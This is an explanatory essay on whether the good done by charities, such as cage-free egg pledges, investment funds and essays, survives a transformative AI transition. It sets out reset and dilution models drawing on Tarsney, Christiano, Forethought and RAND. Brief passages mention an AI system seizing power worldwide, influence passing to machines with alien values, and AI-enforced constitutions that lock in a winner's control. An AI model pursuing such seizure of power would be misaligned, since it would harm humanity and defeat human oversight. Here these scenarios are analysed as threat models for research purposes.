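# Does an AI transition erase earlier effects or only shrink them?

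## What does it mean for an effect to survive an AI transition?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which it arrives and reshapes the economy, institutions and decision-making. A farm-welfare campaign, an endowment or a book may need decades to do most of its good, and a transition during that time could prevent the remaining good, reduce it or occasionally increase it.

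The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition, then gives a longer one. Under the longer definition, AI counts as transformative if it could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also counts if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would also qualify if it became the main driver of a change that large. AI could meet this definition without being conscious or having the full range of human abilities.

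AI must cause a very large change to count as transformative. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser explains that people tend to picture something much smaller because the term reminds them of the "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

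The definition is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on the scale of the industrial revolution. More importantly for this question, the definition specifies how large the change is but not what changes, so we can't infer from the size of the transition whether a given effect will outlast it. Someone who campaigned in 1800 for kinder treatment of plough oxen would eventually have lost the whole object of the campaign, because tractors replaced oxen, while someone who founded a university that year might have lost nothing.

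Funders have only begun to ask about the latter. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health concedes that the vast majority of the organisation's work on health, science and economic growth is not focused on transformative AI, and offers $10–30 million for projects that would help close the gap. Among other projects, it suggests research on how estimates of cost-effectiveness should change. It keeps the old questions of who benefits, by how much, at what cost, and compared to what alternative, but AI complicates the last of these.

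### An effect is a difference between two worlds

An intervention's effect is the difference between the world with the intervention and the same world without it. This is easy to confuse with what the intervention produced, such as a signed pledge, a bank balance or a published text. The effect can continue after the product is gone. For example, a company may abandon a promise about eggs after its suppliers have built new barns, and the suppliers may keep using the barns. A pledge can also remain after its effect has ended, as when it stays on a company's website for years after a law has made it redundant.

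Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same distinction to the very long run. If either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives, the system of government might change dramatically over time, but the value of the future could still depend on which country it was. The essay takes its definition of "lock-in", which allows for continued change, from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards.

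Forethought is responding to the objection that the effects of what people do now "wash out" over long enough periods. An effect escapes this objection only if it is path-dependent (history could easily have gone without it), extremely persistent, and predictable in its influence on how good the future is. This test is much stricter than surviving an AI transition, since an effect could survive the transition intact and fade a century later.

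### Three cases

The first case is a food company's pledge to campaigners that it will buy only cage-free eggs. For the effect to remain after a transition, the company or a successor must still exist and buy eggs, those eggs must still come from hens, and somebody must be able to hold the company to its pledge. It must also still be true that the company would buy eggs from caged hens without the pledge.

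Another example is a fund that a donor invests now to give away later, perhaps after the transition, when she hopes to know better what is worth paying for. For the fund to have its effect, her legal claim to the assets has to hold, the assets have to keep their purchasing power, and whoever controls them by then has to want to give them away. There must also be some need left that money can meet. The size of the effect depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. If she would have spent it on herself, the effect is everything the later gift achieves. If she would have given it away at once, the effect is only what the later gift achieves beyond what the earlier one would have. The examples below assume she would have spent it on herself.

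The last case is an essay, for example one on how people ought to treat animals. An AI company collects it, along with a large amount of other text, for pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how the model behaves. For the essay to have a lasting effect, it must change the model's behavior, and that change must survive post-training. Later models must then learn from the essay too, or from text that the earlier model wrote, and their behavior must affect something that matters. This chain is longer than the other two and much harder to inspect, because the essay's author can't look up its effect the way campaigners can look up whether a company still has an egg policy.

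### How an effect gets lost

Suppose the pledge keeps 100,000 hens a year out of cages they would otherwise have lived in. That difference between the world with the pledge and the world without it can fall to zero in three ways.

The company can undo the effect by dropping the pledge. The hens then go back into cages, and the world comes to look as it would have without the pledge.

The effect can become moot. If a cheaper way of making egg protein ends hen farming, neither world has caged hens, and a promise about cages has nothing to apply to. The fund's effect would also become moot if money could no longer buy anything that people lacked, as would the essay's if builders of later AI systems stopped training them on human writing.

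An effect can also end because the same result would have happened anyway. If a government later bans cages, the 100,000 hens would be out of them with or without the campaign. This problem already makes it hard to measure what egg campaigns achieve. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that a surge in company commitments does not prove that campaigners caused it, because legislation could be the reason. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012 (it still permits "enriched" ones), and ten US states have banned battery cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both.

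The effect is zero in all three situations, but the hens are caged in one, absent in another and out of their cages in the last. An advocate should be sorry about the dropped pledge and delighted by the ban, even though her pledge makes no difference after either. An effect can therefore fail to survive without things going badly.

These losses already occur together in real pledges, without AI being involved. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal-protection groups, reports that Unilever promised in March 2018 to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide. It says that in late 2025, after a corporate restructuring, Unilever quietly cut the promise back to Europe and North America. Unilever says it has reached 100% in those two regions. FarmingUK's *Animal welfare charity hits out as Unilever drops cage-free commitment* relays a worldwide figure of 68% before the reversal. The coalition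 estimates that Unilever's eggs come from nearly 5 million hens a year, more than 1.3 million of them in emerging markets.

On those numbers, somewhat less than three quarters of the hens are still under the pledge. The surviving share of the effect is probably smaller. Unilever kept its promise in the regions where laws and other buyers were already pushing farmers the same way, so some of the hens still covered would have left their cages anyway. It dropped the promise where, according to the Open Wing Alliance, protection is weakest. These figures come from campaigners, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact.

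Some other companies have done better, and some worse. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) credits Danone with buying only cage-free eggs since 2020 and Hershey with doing so since 2022, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their policies and missed their 2025 deadlines. The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A is a borderline case. According to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*, the chain has not met its pledge but follows state law, so its customers in California and Colorado would get cage-free eggs even if it had never made the pledge.

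The fund may be most likely to lose its effect while keeping its money if somebody else solves the problem first. Coefficient Giving describes a future in which AI drives explosive growth and makes a rapid end to global poverty technically possible. If governments then ended poverty, money saved for the poor would arrive too late. But Coefficient Giving adds that nothing guarantees how the gains would be shared, and if poverty persisted despite great wealth, the fund could still have plenty to do.

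### Undercut and outweighed

Everything so far concerns how a transition could undercut an intervention by taking away some or all of its effect. An intervention can also keep its effect but be outweighed by something else. For example, the company might keep its word and the hens might stay out of their cages, but a donor might still decide that her money would do more good in AI safety.

People who say that AI makes some other kind of work pointless often have both undercutting and outweighing in mind, and the two claims need different replies. Evidence that food companies will keep their pledges through a transition counters the claim of undercutting, but not the claim of outweighing, which is about relative size and would stand even if every pledge lasted forever. Showing that animal campaigns will lose their effects doesn't help the case for AI safety either, since current work on AI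 may also fail to carry over into a very different world.

The claim of outweighing usually rests on the stakes, V, which is the value that depends on decisions made after the transition. If V is enormous, a small chance of improving those decisions can be worth more than a guaranteed benefit to hens. But a large V does not count against all ordinary work, because the essay's value also rises with V if it shifts those decisions even slightly.

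### The basic formula and the two models

The total value of an intervention has a part that comes before the transition and a part that comes after:

**Total value = B + f × A**

B is the value of the effect up to the transition. A is the value the effect would have afterwards if it survived in full. The retention factor, f, is the fraction of the effect that remains. For an intervention that works by influencing later decisions, A is a fraction of the stakes, V. For example, if an essay would add a millionth of V if its effect survived in full, its A is V/1,000,000.

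Suppose the pledge does 100 units of good a year, the transition comes in ten years, and the company would otherwise have kept buying eggs for thirty years after that. Then B is 1,000 and A is 3,000. The pledge is worth 4,000 units if the effect fully survives (f = 1), 1,750 if a quarter of it remains, and 1,000 if none does.

The value of f can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The essay would have an f above 1 if AI systems that had absorbed its argument came to advise far more people than would ever have read it. A negative f means that the effect has turned harmful. This would happen to the pledge if lawmakers copied its terms into a durable statute on how laying hens must be kept, and the statute then kept egg farming going when it would otherwise have died out.

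In the reset model, the world after the transition no longer depends on whether the intervention took place, so f is 0. In the dilution model, the actor's share of influence shrinks during the transition, so f falls to some fraction above 0.

In both models, the transition leaves unchanged the benefits that people or animals have already received. No later coup, invention or change of management can undo the year a hen has already spent outside a cage. In the example, even the harshest possible reset leaves the pledge with its 1,000 units, though that figure depends on the guess that the transition is ten years away and would halve if it came in five. The fund has no such minimum, because it helps nobody until somebody spends the money. If the donor waits until after the transition, B is zero and f multiplies the fund's entire effect.

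## How does the reset model work, and who uses it?

The mathematics of the reset model comes from a debate about much longer periods than an AI transition. Longtermists hold that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very far future. An obvious objection is that nobody can predict effects that far ahead. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) turns one version of this objection into a formula, so readers can enter numbers and see how unpredictable the future would have to be for the objection to succeed. Some advisers to animal charities and global-health funders now apply much the same mathematics to AI.

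### Two states of the world

Tarsney considers interventions that try to put the world into a better state, S, when it would otherwise be in a worse one, ¬S ("not S"). In his main example, S means that an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere in the part of the universe reachable from Earth, and ¬S means that none does. The intervention is a grant to reduce the risk of human extinction, for instance through research on pandemics.

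For the grant to make a lasting difference, both S and ¬S must be states that would last once the world is in them. The requirement that ¬S last is easier to overlook. For example, if another civilisation would soon have replaced an extinct humanity, preventing the extinction achieves less than it seems to.

Tarsney calls anything that ends the difference an "exogenous nullifying event". A negative event, such as a war that killed everyone, puts the world into ¬S. A positive event puts the world into S. For example, a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had died out, or settlers might arrive from another part of the universe. "Exogenous" means that the event is just as likely with the grant as without it.

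The grant adds no value after the first such event, because from then on the world is the same as it would have been without the grant. For example, one world might have a civilisation because the grant worked, while another has none because nobody made the grant. If a cosmic catastrophe then destroys all intelligent life, both worlds are in ¬S. If a new species evolves instead and builds a civilisation in the second world, both are in S. In either case, the good the grant did before the event still counts.

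The same reasoning covers the three ways a cage-free pledge can lose its effect. Dropping the pledge is a negative event, a ban on cages is a positive one, and the end of hen farming is neither. All three make the two worlds match, so the arithmetic is the same.

### From a yearly risk to a discount

Let r be the hazard rate, the yearly probability of a nullifying event given that none has happened yet, and suppose it is constant. Divide a period of t years into n short pieces. The chance of getting through one piece without an event is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − rt/n)^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. If r is 10% a year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting ten years and a 5% chance of lasting thirty.

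The expected value of the intervention is then:

**EV = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt**

Here p is how much the intervention raises the probability that the world starts out in S, and v(t) is how much better S is than ¬S in year t. The integral adds up the yearly benefits, each multiplied by the chance that no nullifying event has happened by then. If v is the same every year and the end is far off, the sum comes to p × v/r, as if the effect lasted 1/r years and then stopped.

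For example, suppose a pledge does 100 units of good a year for up to forty years, and each year there is a 10% chance of a reset. The formula gives 982 units, close to the 1,000 units the pledge would be worth if a reset were certain to come after exactly ten years.

Some economists discount the future for the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and e^(−rt) works in the same way. Tarsney (2019), in a talk with the same title as the paper, points out that his rate also includes good events.

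### The two break-even rates

Tarsney uses the formula to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. He bases this on an estimate by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, that its cheapest life-saving programme saves a life for about $3,000. The second is reducing the risk of extinction, for which he uses deliberately unfavourable numbers. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving those years would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so p is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10^−14.

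In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. That is 600,000 times what the public-health grant achieves. Multiplying 600,000 by p gives 0.000000012, so the extinction grant is worth that many public-health grants for each year its effect is expected to last. The two grants are equally valuable when r is also 0.000000012 a year, or one nullifying event in about 83 million years. Tarsney thinks it would take a lot of optimism to expect an Earth-bound civilisation to be that safe.

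In the cubic growth model, humanity starts settling other stars a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of space it occupies then grows with the cube of time, and the number of people who stand to lose from extinction grows roughly in proportion. The break-even rate rises to about 0.000135 a year, or one event in about 7,400 years. Below that rate, the extinction grant is worth more than the public-health grant, by a factor of 3.32 at a rate of 0.0001 and about 33,000 at 0.00001. The factor rises so steeply because a tenfold drop in the rate gives humanity ten times as long and, over that time, about a thousand times as many stars.

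These break-even rates apply only to Tarsney's comparison. If $1 million reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and the future Earth supported a hundred times as much value as it does now, the steady-state threshold would rise from 0.000000012 to about 0.006. A pledge or a school has its own costs and benefits, and so its own break-even rate. A guess that the yearly chance of an AI transition is far above 0.000135 therefore doesn't show that ordinary charity has no lasting value.

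Tarsney also considers what follows if we don't know r. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 0.000001 or lower. The chance of both is one in a million, but on his other assumptions that is enough to make the extinction grant worth at least 47 times as much as the public-health grant. Tarsney is uneasy about this, because the case for prioritizing the far future may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

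### Effects that come in degrees

An all-or-nothing model suits Tarsney's example because a civilisation either exists or doesn't. It is still a simplification, as he acknowledges, because research on making AI safe might both raise the chance that humanity survives and improve the lives of the survivors. Tarsney counts only one objective because he thinks the most important one will usually outweigh the others by a large factor.

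He also describes a case that his model excludes, in which shocks keep arriving but none of them is a reset. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values moves up or down by one step at random in each period, and a campaign raises it from +2 to +3. The next random step may take it down again, but every later step starts one place higher than it would have without the campaign, so the society's expected position is one step higher forever.

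Applying the reset model to an effect that comes in degrees therefore assumes that a single event removes all of it and that lesser events remove none. Unilever's retreat from its worldwide egg pledge does not fit this assumption, because the company kept the pledge in Europe and North America. If an analyst defined S as "the pledge covers the whole world", the model would count the hens still under the pledge as lost.

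The constant hazard rate is also harder to defend for AI. Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, and he assumes a constant rate because he thinks we know too little about the far future to say that one century is more dangerous than another. *Summary*, Thornley's short account of the paper, notes that this allows the risk to be higher in the near term. An AI transition might come within decades, well before the model starts, and we have plenty of evidence about which of those decades are more likely.

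Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry (2022) object to the late start. Someone who doubts that effects last will expect most of them to disappear in the first thousand years, which the hazard rate leaves out. Tarsney does allow for losses in that period, because p is the change in the probability of S at the end of it. But he estimates p from the amount of work that $1 million buys, with no evidence about how quickly effects fade, so the objection has some force. To use the model for AI, one has to apply the hazard rate from today.

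When the hazard rate is uncertain, using a single average rate can badly understate how much survives in the long run. Suppose an advocate thinks that rates of 10% and 1% a year are equally likely. Her effect then has a 31% chance of lasting fifty years, but if she used the average rate of 5.5%, she would get only 6%. If the effect does last that long, the lower rate was probably the right one.

The reset model also assumes that nullifying events are exogenous. A hen-welfare campaign is unlikely to alter when or how transformative AI arrives, but a campaign for AI regulation might change both. The hazard rate would then depend on the intervention, and the formula would no longer hold as it stands.

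Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because other people can undo a reform or achieve it later anyway. That supports some discount on ordinary advocacy, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be or whether the loss will come all at once.

### The advice to animal advocates

Anima International, an animal-protection organisation, asked for advice on what very advanced AI should mean for animal advocates. Two researchers spent about three days on the question and describe their conclusions as tentative. They divide the future into a "normal" era and a "transformed" one, with a "paradigm shift" in between. They recommend valuing any effect after the shift at about zero, unless advocates have a specific and convincing reason to think it will survive. Under this rule, an advocate who expects McDonald's to honour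 its cage-free pledge for ten more years would count only those ten years of benefit. In the formula B + f × A, B stays and f is zero by default.

One reason they give is that the methods advocates now use would stop working. If an AI system seized power worldwide, every corporate commitment and animal-welfare policy could become void. A less dramatic change might also void a pledge by making the company, its eggs or its cages obsolete, although other advocates dispute this for cage-free pledges.

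They also argue that it is hard to tell whether a later effect would be good or bad. Suppose farming would have died out because it was no longer profitable, but advocates had by then taught AI systems some narrow beliefs about what is good for farmed animals. The systems might keep farms going to apply those beliefs, and f would then be negative.

These two reasons support different claims. If the lever breaks, the worlds with and without the intervention become the same, which is a reset in Tarsney's sense. If the direction is unclear, the two worlds may remain very different, but the *expected* difference is zero because possible benefits and harms cancel out. A donor who has to decide today can treat both cases as f = 0. But research could be very valuable when the direction is unclear, because it could reveal which way the effect will go, while it can't make a broken lever useful again.

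The researchers' worry about direction is also why they don't follow Tarsney in letting small chances of a lasting effect dominate the calculation. They think high stakes after the transition don't justify acting on a slight chance of influencing them, because a slight chance of doing harm is just as easy to imagine. This is a good reply when nobody can say how an intervention would affect the transformed world, but it is weaker when there is a plausible route by which the benefit would continue and no equally plausible route to harm. If a pledge would be worth 3,000 units after the transition and has a 10% chance of surviving intact, rounding that chance down to zero leaves out 300 units of expected value.

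The researchers illustrate their advice with *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, which includes a curve for the probability that corporate commitments will still be relevant in each future year. On that curve, the median commitment stays relevant for 37 years. The researchers' alternative, which they describe as a simple 10%-a-year model, lowers the median to 9 years. (A risk of exactly 10% a year from the start would give a median of about seven years, so the 9-year figure must depend on something besides the rate.) If a commitment does the same amount of good each year and the two curves have roughly the same shape, the change removes about three quarters of the commitment's value. The researchers think this kind of discounting is worth doing, but they don't strongly endorse their own curve and are unsure how much it would change advocates' priorities.

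They allow some exceptions. Money, skills and contacts that advocates can redirect once they see what the new world is like may keep their value. Work to stop harmful practices from becoming permanent, such as a law requiring the government to keep buying animal products nobody wants, may also keep its value. The researchers concede in a footnote that a partial or gradual framework might be better than a single paradigm shift, and that farming might go through its own shift. They chose the simple version mostly without trying others.

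### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell has compared charities using a discount rate of 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some major change makes its estimates irrelevant. A critic argued in 2022 that this was too low if transformative AI counts as such a change. A 50% chance of transformative AI within eighteen years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 3.8% a year, because 0.962 multiplied by itself eighteen times is about one half. That is 2.4 points more than GiveWell allows for all major changes combined. The critic rounded this gap up to 3 points to account for changes other than AI, which gave a total rate of 7%.

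At a total discount rate of 7%, the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities falls by 45 to 46%. These charities treat children for parasitic worms, and GiveWell expects much of the benefit to come decades later, when the children earn more as adults. Adding 3 points to the discount rate multiplies the benefit in year t by a further e^(−0.03t), so a benefit thirty years away keeps 41% of the value it had at the old rate. With a slower timeline and a total rate of 5%, the cost-effectiveness of deworming falls by 19%.

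Joshi, writing for the charity-research group SoGive, also thinks GiveWell's allowance is too low but proposes a smaller change. He puts catastrophic risk at 2.3% a year and recommends a total rate of 4.8%, which lowers the cost-effectiveness of deworming by about 15%. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* spent little time on this allowance because its authors expected to find few major improvements or to make slow progress.

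The 7% figure is based on the assumption that the benefit ends when transformative AI arrives, which may be wrong. The poorest countries might not feel much change until years later, and until then the extra earnings would matter as much as before. If the transition then made everyone rich, those earnings would hardly matter, but saving a child's life could be worth more than GiveWell assumes, since the child might live longer and better. One discount rate seems unlikely to be right for both kinds of benefit. Joshi also finds that GiveWell applies its allowance for catastrophes inconsistently between outcomes.

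### Spending on fast and slow benefits

A discount rate changes what each project is worth. Tristan Cook's simple model also calculates how a funder of global health or animal welfare should spread its spending over time. It divides projects into fast ones, which do all their good within a year, and slow ones, which do good for many years. Fast projects include pain relief and paying people to eat fewer animal products for a while. Slow projects include education and animal-welfare laws.

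Spending on slow projects builds up a stock of benefits that gradually shrinks, while spending on fast projects produces a benefit at once. The model adds the two together for each year and multiplies the sum by the probability that the AI transition has not happened yet. This probability replaces e^(−rt) and can follow any timeline, not just one with a constant hazard rate. The funder then chooses the spending plan with the highest total. Each kind of project has diminishing returns, so the best plan usually includes some of both.

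In Cook's main example, the best fast projects do five times as much good in their first year as the best slow ones, but only a quarter as much in the long run. In a rough calculation, a slow project that does one unit of good in its first year, with benefits that fade by 5% a year, does about twenty units in total, against five for the fast project. If the AI transition adds a 15% yearly chance of a reset, the slow project's expected benefits shrink by about 20% a year, and its expected total falls to about five, the same as the fast project's.

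The model includes a 50% chance that the funder gets a year's warning of the transition, in which case it spends all its remaining money on fast projects. Shorter timelines shift money towards fast projects even without a warning. Cook cautions that the results are sensitive to the inputs and that he built the model for illustration, not to guide decisions. The shift towards fast projects also depends on his assumption that slow projects do no good after the transition. If an animal-welfare law kept preventing suffering after the transition, the model would lead the funder to spend too little on it.

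## How does the dilution model work?

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) advise valuing later effects at about zero. A commenter, OscarD, suggested starting instead from the expectation that people's values will shape the future roughly in line with how much money and power those people have now. If so, recruiting more people who care about animals, or making those people richer, would still help animals after the transition. OscarD calls this a very rough approximation and does not think it fully robust.

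The dilution model expresses that approximation as a formula. Everyone with some power over the future holds a share of that power. The transition changes the shares, and an earlier effect shrinks or grows with the share held by the people who carry it on.

### The share and its marginal value

Suppose a group holds *a* units of influence over the future and everyone else holds *b* units. The group's share is:

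**s = a / (a + b)**

The model combines wealth, votes, public office and persuasive power into a single scale of influence. Nobody has such a scale, so the units only help work out what happens when one side's total grows faster than the other's.

Suppose animal advocates hold 2 out of 100 units, or 2%. The transition then adds 900 units, all going to AI systems or owners with no interest in animals. The advocates still have 2 units, but the total is now 1,000, so their share is 0.2%. If their effect on the future is proportional to their share, the retention factor f is 0.1.

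A donor will usually care more about what one extra unit of influence would add. Differentiating the share with respect to *a* gives:

**ds/da = b / (a + b)²**

Before the transition this is 98/10,000, so an extra unit raises the advocates' share by nearly one percentage point. Afterwards it is 998/1,000,000, or about a tenth of a point. (If the advocates win the unit over from somebody else, the total stays the same and the gain is 1/(a + b), which is almost identical for a small group.)

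Dilution can make an extra unit of influence more valuable to a group that already holds more than half of the total. A group with 99 of 100 units raises its share by only 0.01 percentage points when it gains another, because it already holds nearly all of them. After outsiders receive 900 units, gaining another raises the group's share by 0.09 points.

### A smaller share of larger stakes

The value of the advocates' influence is their share multiplied by the stakes, V. If V is 1 before the transition, their 2% share is worth 0.02. If the transition raises V to 50, for instance because the decisions affect the treatment of many more beings, their remaining 0.2% share is worth 0.1, which is five times as much as before even though the share has fallen by nine tenths.

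In the formula B + f × A, A is 1 because full survival would have given them 2% of 50. Since f is 0.1, the part after the transition comes to 0.1. An extra unit of influence also becomes about five times as valuable. In general, influence becomes more valuable whenever the stakes grow by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

The fiftyfold growth is an invented number, and the true figure could be far higher or lower. Growth also helps only interventions that work by influencing later decisions. For example, a pledge that covers 100,000 hens will not cover more hens if humanity settles other planets.

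The example also assumed that none of the 900 new units would go to advocates. If AI systems act for their owners, and people own them in proportion to what they already have, the advocates get 18 of the new units. They then hold 20 of the 1,000 units, which is still 2%, so there is no dilution. If the advocates had instead invested early in AI companies and got 45 of the new units, their share would rise to 4.7% and f would be 2.35.

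Michael St Jules, another commenter on the advice from Lizka and West, imagines advocates who earn enough from such investments to pay farms to give up cages. He adds that, for anyone with little say over that money, this amounts to somebody else solving the problem later. The movement's share would have grown, but a cage-free pledge from 2026 would have lost its effect, since the hens would have left their cages anyway.

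### How shares become outcomes

Suppose the advocates keep their 2%. What they get for it depends on how the world turns influence into decisions.

Under a proportional split, a group with a 2% share controls 2% of resources and runs that part of the world as it likes. Under a lottery weighted by share, the group has a 2% chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing. Under majority rule, the other 98% outvote the group and it gets nothing.

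The split and the lottery have the same expected value if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to the group. The split is worth more if the group has modest wants. For example, if its satisfaction rose with the square root of what it received, 2% of resources would give it 14% of the satisfaction of having everything, whereas the lottery ticket would still be worth 2%.

Majority rule looks worst for a small group, though that depends on what everyone else thinks. Suppose total support for protecting animals, including people outside the movement, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. Then one more percentage point of support raises the chance of a majority by five points, which is much more than a proportional return. If support is between 0 and 20%, the extra point makes no difference. A fall in the advocates' share from 2% to 0.2% would not hurt their chances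 either, because they already had no chance of winning.

The lottery is a reasonable way to represent a contest that one side wins outright. Forethought describes how a winner could make its victory last. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it, and give that system authority over the robots and AI systems that serve as army and police. The dominant power could also store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose.

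The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "attractor state" for a condition the world tends to stay in once it gets there. A constitution enforced in this way would be an attractor state, and so are the two states in Tarsney's reset model.

Suppose the winner will adopt one of two constitutions, and the one that protects animals is better by a million units of value. The winner has a 30% chance of choosing it without a campaign and a 30.1% chance with one. The campaign's expected effect is 0.1% of a million, or 1,000 units. A campaign half as strong would be worth about 500. If newcomers with ten times as much influence joined the contest and cut the original campaign's effect on the probability to a tenth, that campaign would be worth 100.

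Nobody living under either constitution would see a tenth of an effect. The campaign would have changed which constitution the winner chose in only one case in a thousand. Its expected effect still varies smoothly with the advocates' influence, which is also why the reset and dilution models can sometimes assign the same expected value.

### Do shares of wealth and power persist?

Today's shares can matter after the transition only if they last until then, and history suggests they may not. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world, but he thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this.

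He begins with a deliberately naive model. People use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls this year's resources controls what they produce. If everybody reinvested everything, total resources would grow but each person's share would stay the same. People who spent some of their resources would lose share to people who didn't, until very patient investors owned nearly everything. After that, shares would be stable again, and somebody who acquired 1% of the world's resources could keep 1% for a very long time.

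If the advocates' holdings grow at a yearly rate g₁ and everyone else's at g₂, the ratio a/b changes by a factor of e^((g₁ − g₂)t) over t years. If the advocates gave away enough that their holdings grew one percentage point more slowly than everyone else's, their share would fall from 2% to 1% in about seventy years. With a gap of ten points, which is easier to imagine in an economy that AI has sped up, the same fall would take about seven years.

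Christiano gives four reasons why the naive model fails today, and most of them come back to the fact that the world's most important resource is people, whom nobody can really own or control:

- Children don't reliably share their parents' values, and adults change their minds.
- The owner of 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to wages.
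- Governments tax or confiscate large holdings.
- Owners die, and it is hard to find successors and managers who want exactly what they wanted.

Christiano thinks machine intelligence could reverse all four once it is cheap enough to push human wages below the cost of living. Owners could choose the values of the machines they build. Someone with 1% of the machines would collect 1% of the income from both labour and capital. A machine that shared its owner's values exactly could manage the estate, and its copies could continue to do so indefinitely. Taxation is the least certain of the four. He suggests that machines might win political representation, in which case redistribution would pose no special threat to a set of values held by 1% of them.

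Bad luck weakens the argument less than one might expect. If accidents destroy some of everyone's wealth, total wealth grows more slowly but each owner's share stays the same. If one person's loss is a lucky stranger's gain, a large owner can also place machines where they could receive such gains, and will get a proportional part of them.

Christiano calls the conclusion plausible but very far from certain. He also sees a serious danger that much of the influence will pass during the transition to machines whose values are alien to humans. This would match the earlier example in which advocates get none of the 900 new units, except that other humans would get none either.

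Even if he is right, his argument shows only that owners would keep their shares of capital, and much of an advocacy movement's influence comes from elsewhere. A movement might hold 2% of all influence today through its volunteers, voters and writers while owning 0.2% of the world's capital. If capital became the only source of influence, the movement's share would drop to 0.2% even if every owner's share of capital stayed the same. A donor with a large endowment has less to fear from this than a group that depends on persuading people at their jobs and at the polls.

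Economists disagree about whether capital will become so dominant. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock intervenes, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages. He thinks Piketty is probably right about the future, when machines could do the workers' part. Wealth would then become more concentrated over time, and small savers' shares would shrink even if nobody took anything from them.

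Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this requires one of two extreme assumptions. The first is that machines are perfectly interchangeable with workers, so humans have no comparative advantage in any task. The second is that capital keeps accumulating much faster than labour, which requires returns to stay high enough forever to cover depreciation and persuade people to keep saving. If neither holds, people will keep some income and bargaining power from their work, and Christiano's second reason for doubting the naive model will still apply.

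Forethought gives reasons unrelated to wages for expecting shares to last. Rulers who don't age need no successors. If defending territory becomes much easier than conquering it, weaker groups can keep what they have. Star systems may be especially easy to defend, in which case their initial allocation could last indefinitely, apart from gifts and sales. If star systems went to whoever claimed them first, the groups with the most power when settlement began would keep that power, while an auction would favor the richest bidders at that time.

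The same essay predicts great upheaval before then. In an intelligence explosion, with AI systems speeding up AI research, a small lead could soon become a decisive one. Leaders whose position was secure for ten years could use that time to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. Shares might therefore be very unstable during the transition and very stable after it. The share that matters would be the one a group holds once shares stabilize, which could be very different from its current share.

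### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models the unstable period as a race between two economic blocs. One bloc has an early lead in artificial general intelligence, which the model treats as a perfect substitute for human labour. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it.

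Some forces close these gaps, such as imitation and the spread of knowledge. Others widen them. Wider use of AI teaches the leader how to improve it, better AI leads to wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful, a lead can feed on itself if:

**β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z**

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and the two λs are the rates at which the technology and usage gaps would otherwise close. If both λs are about 20% a year, the right-hand side is about 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2, meaning that each unit of one gap adds more than 0.2 units a year to the other. A lead can therefore last without an intelligence explosion.

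Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the blocs drifted apart slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer by year 20. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

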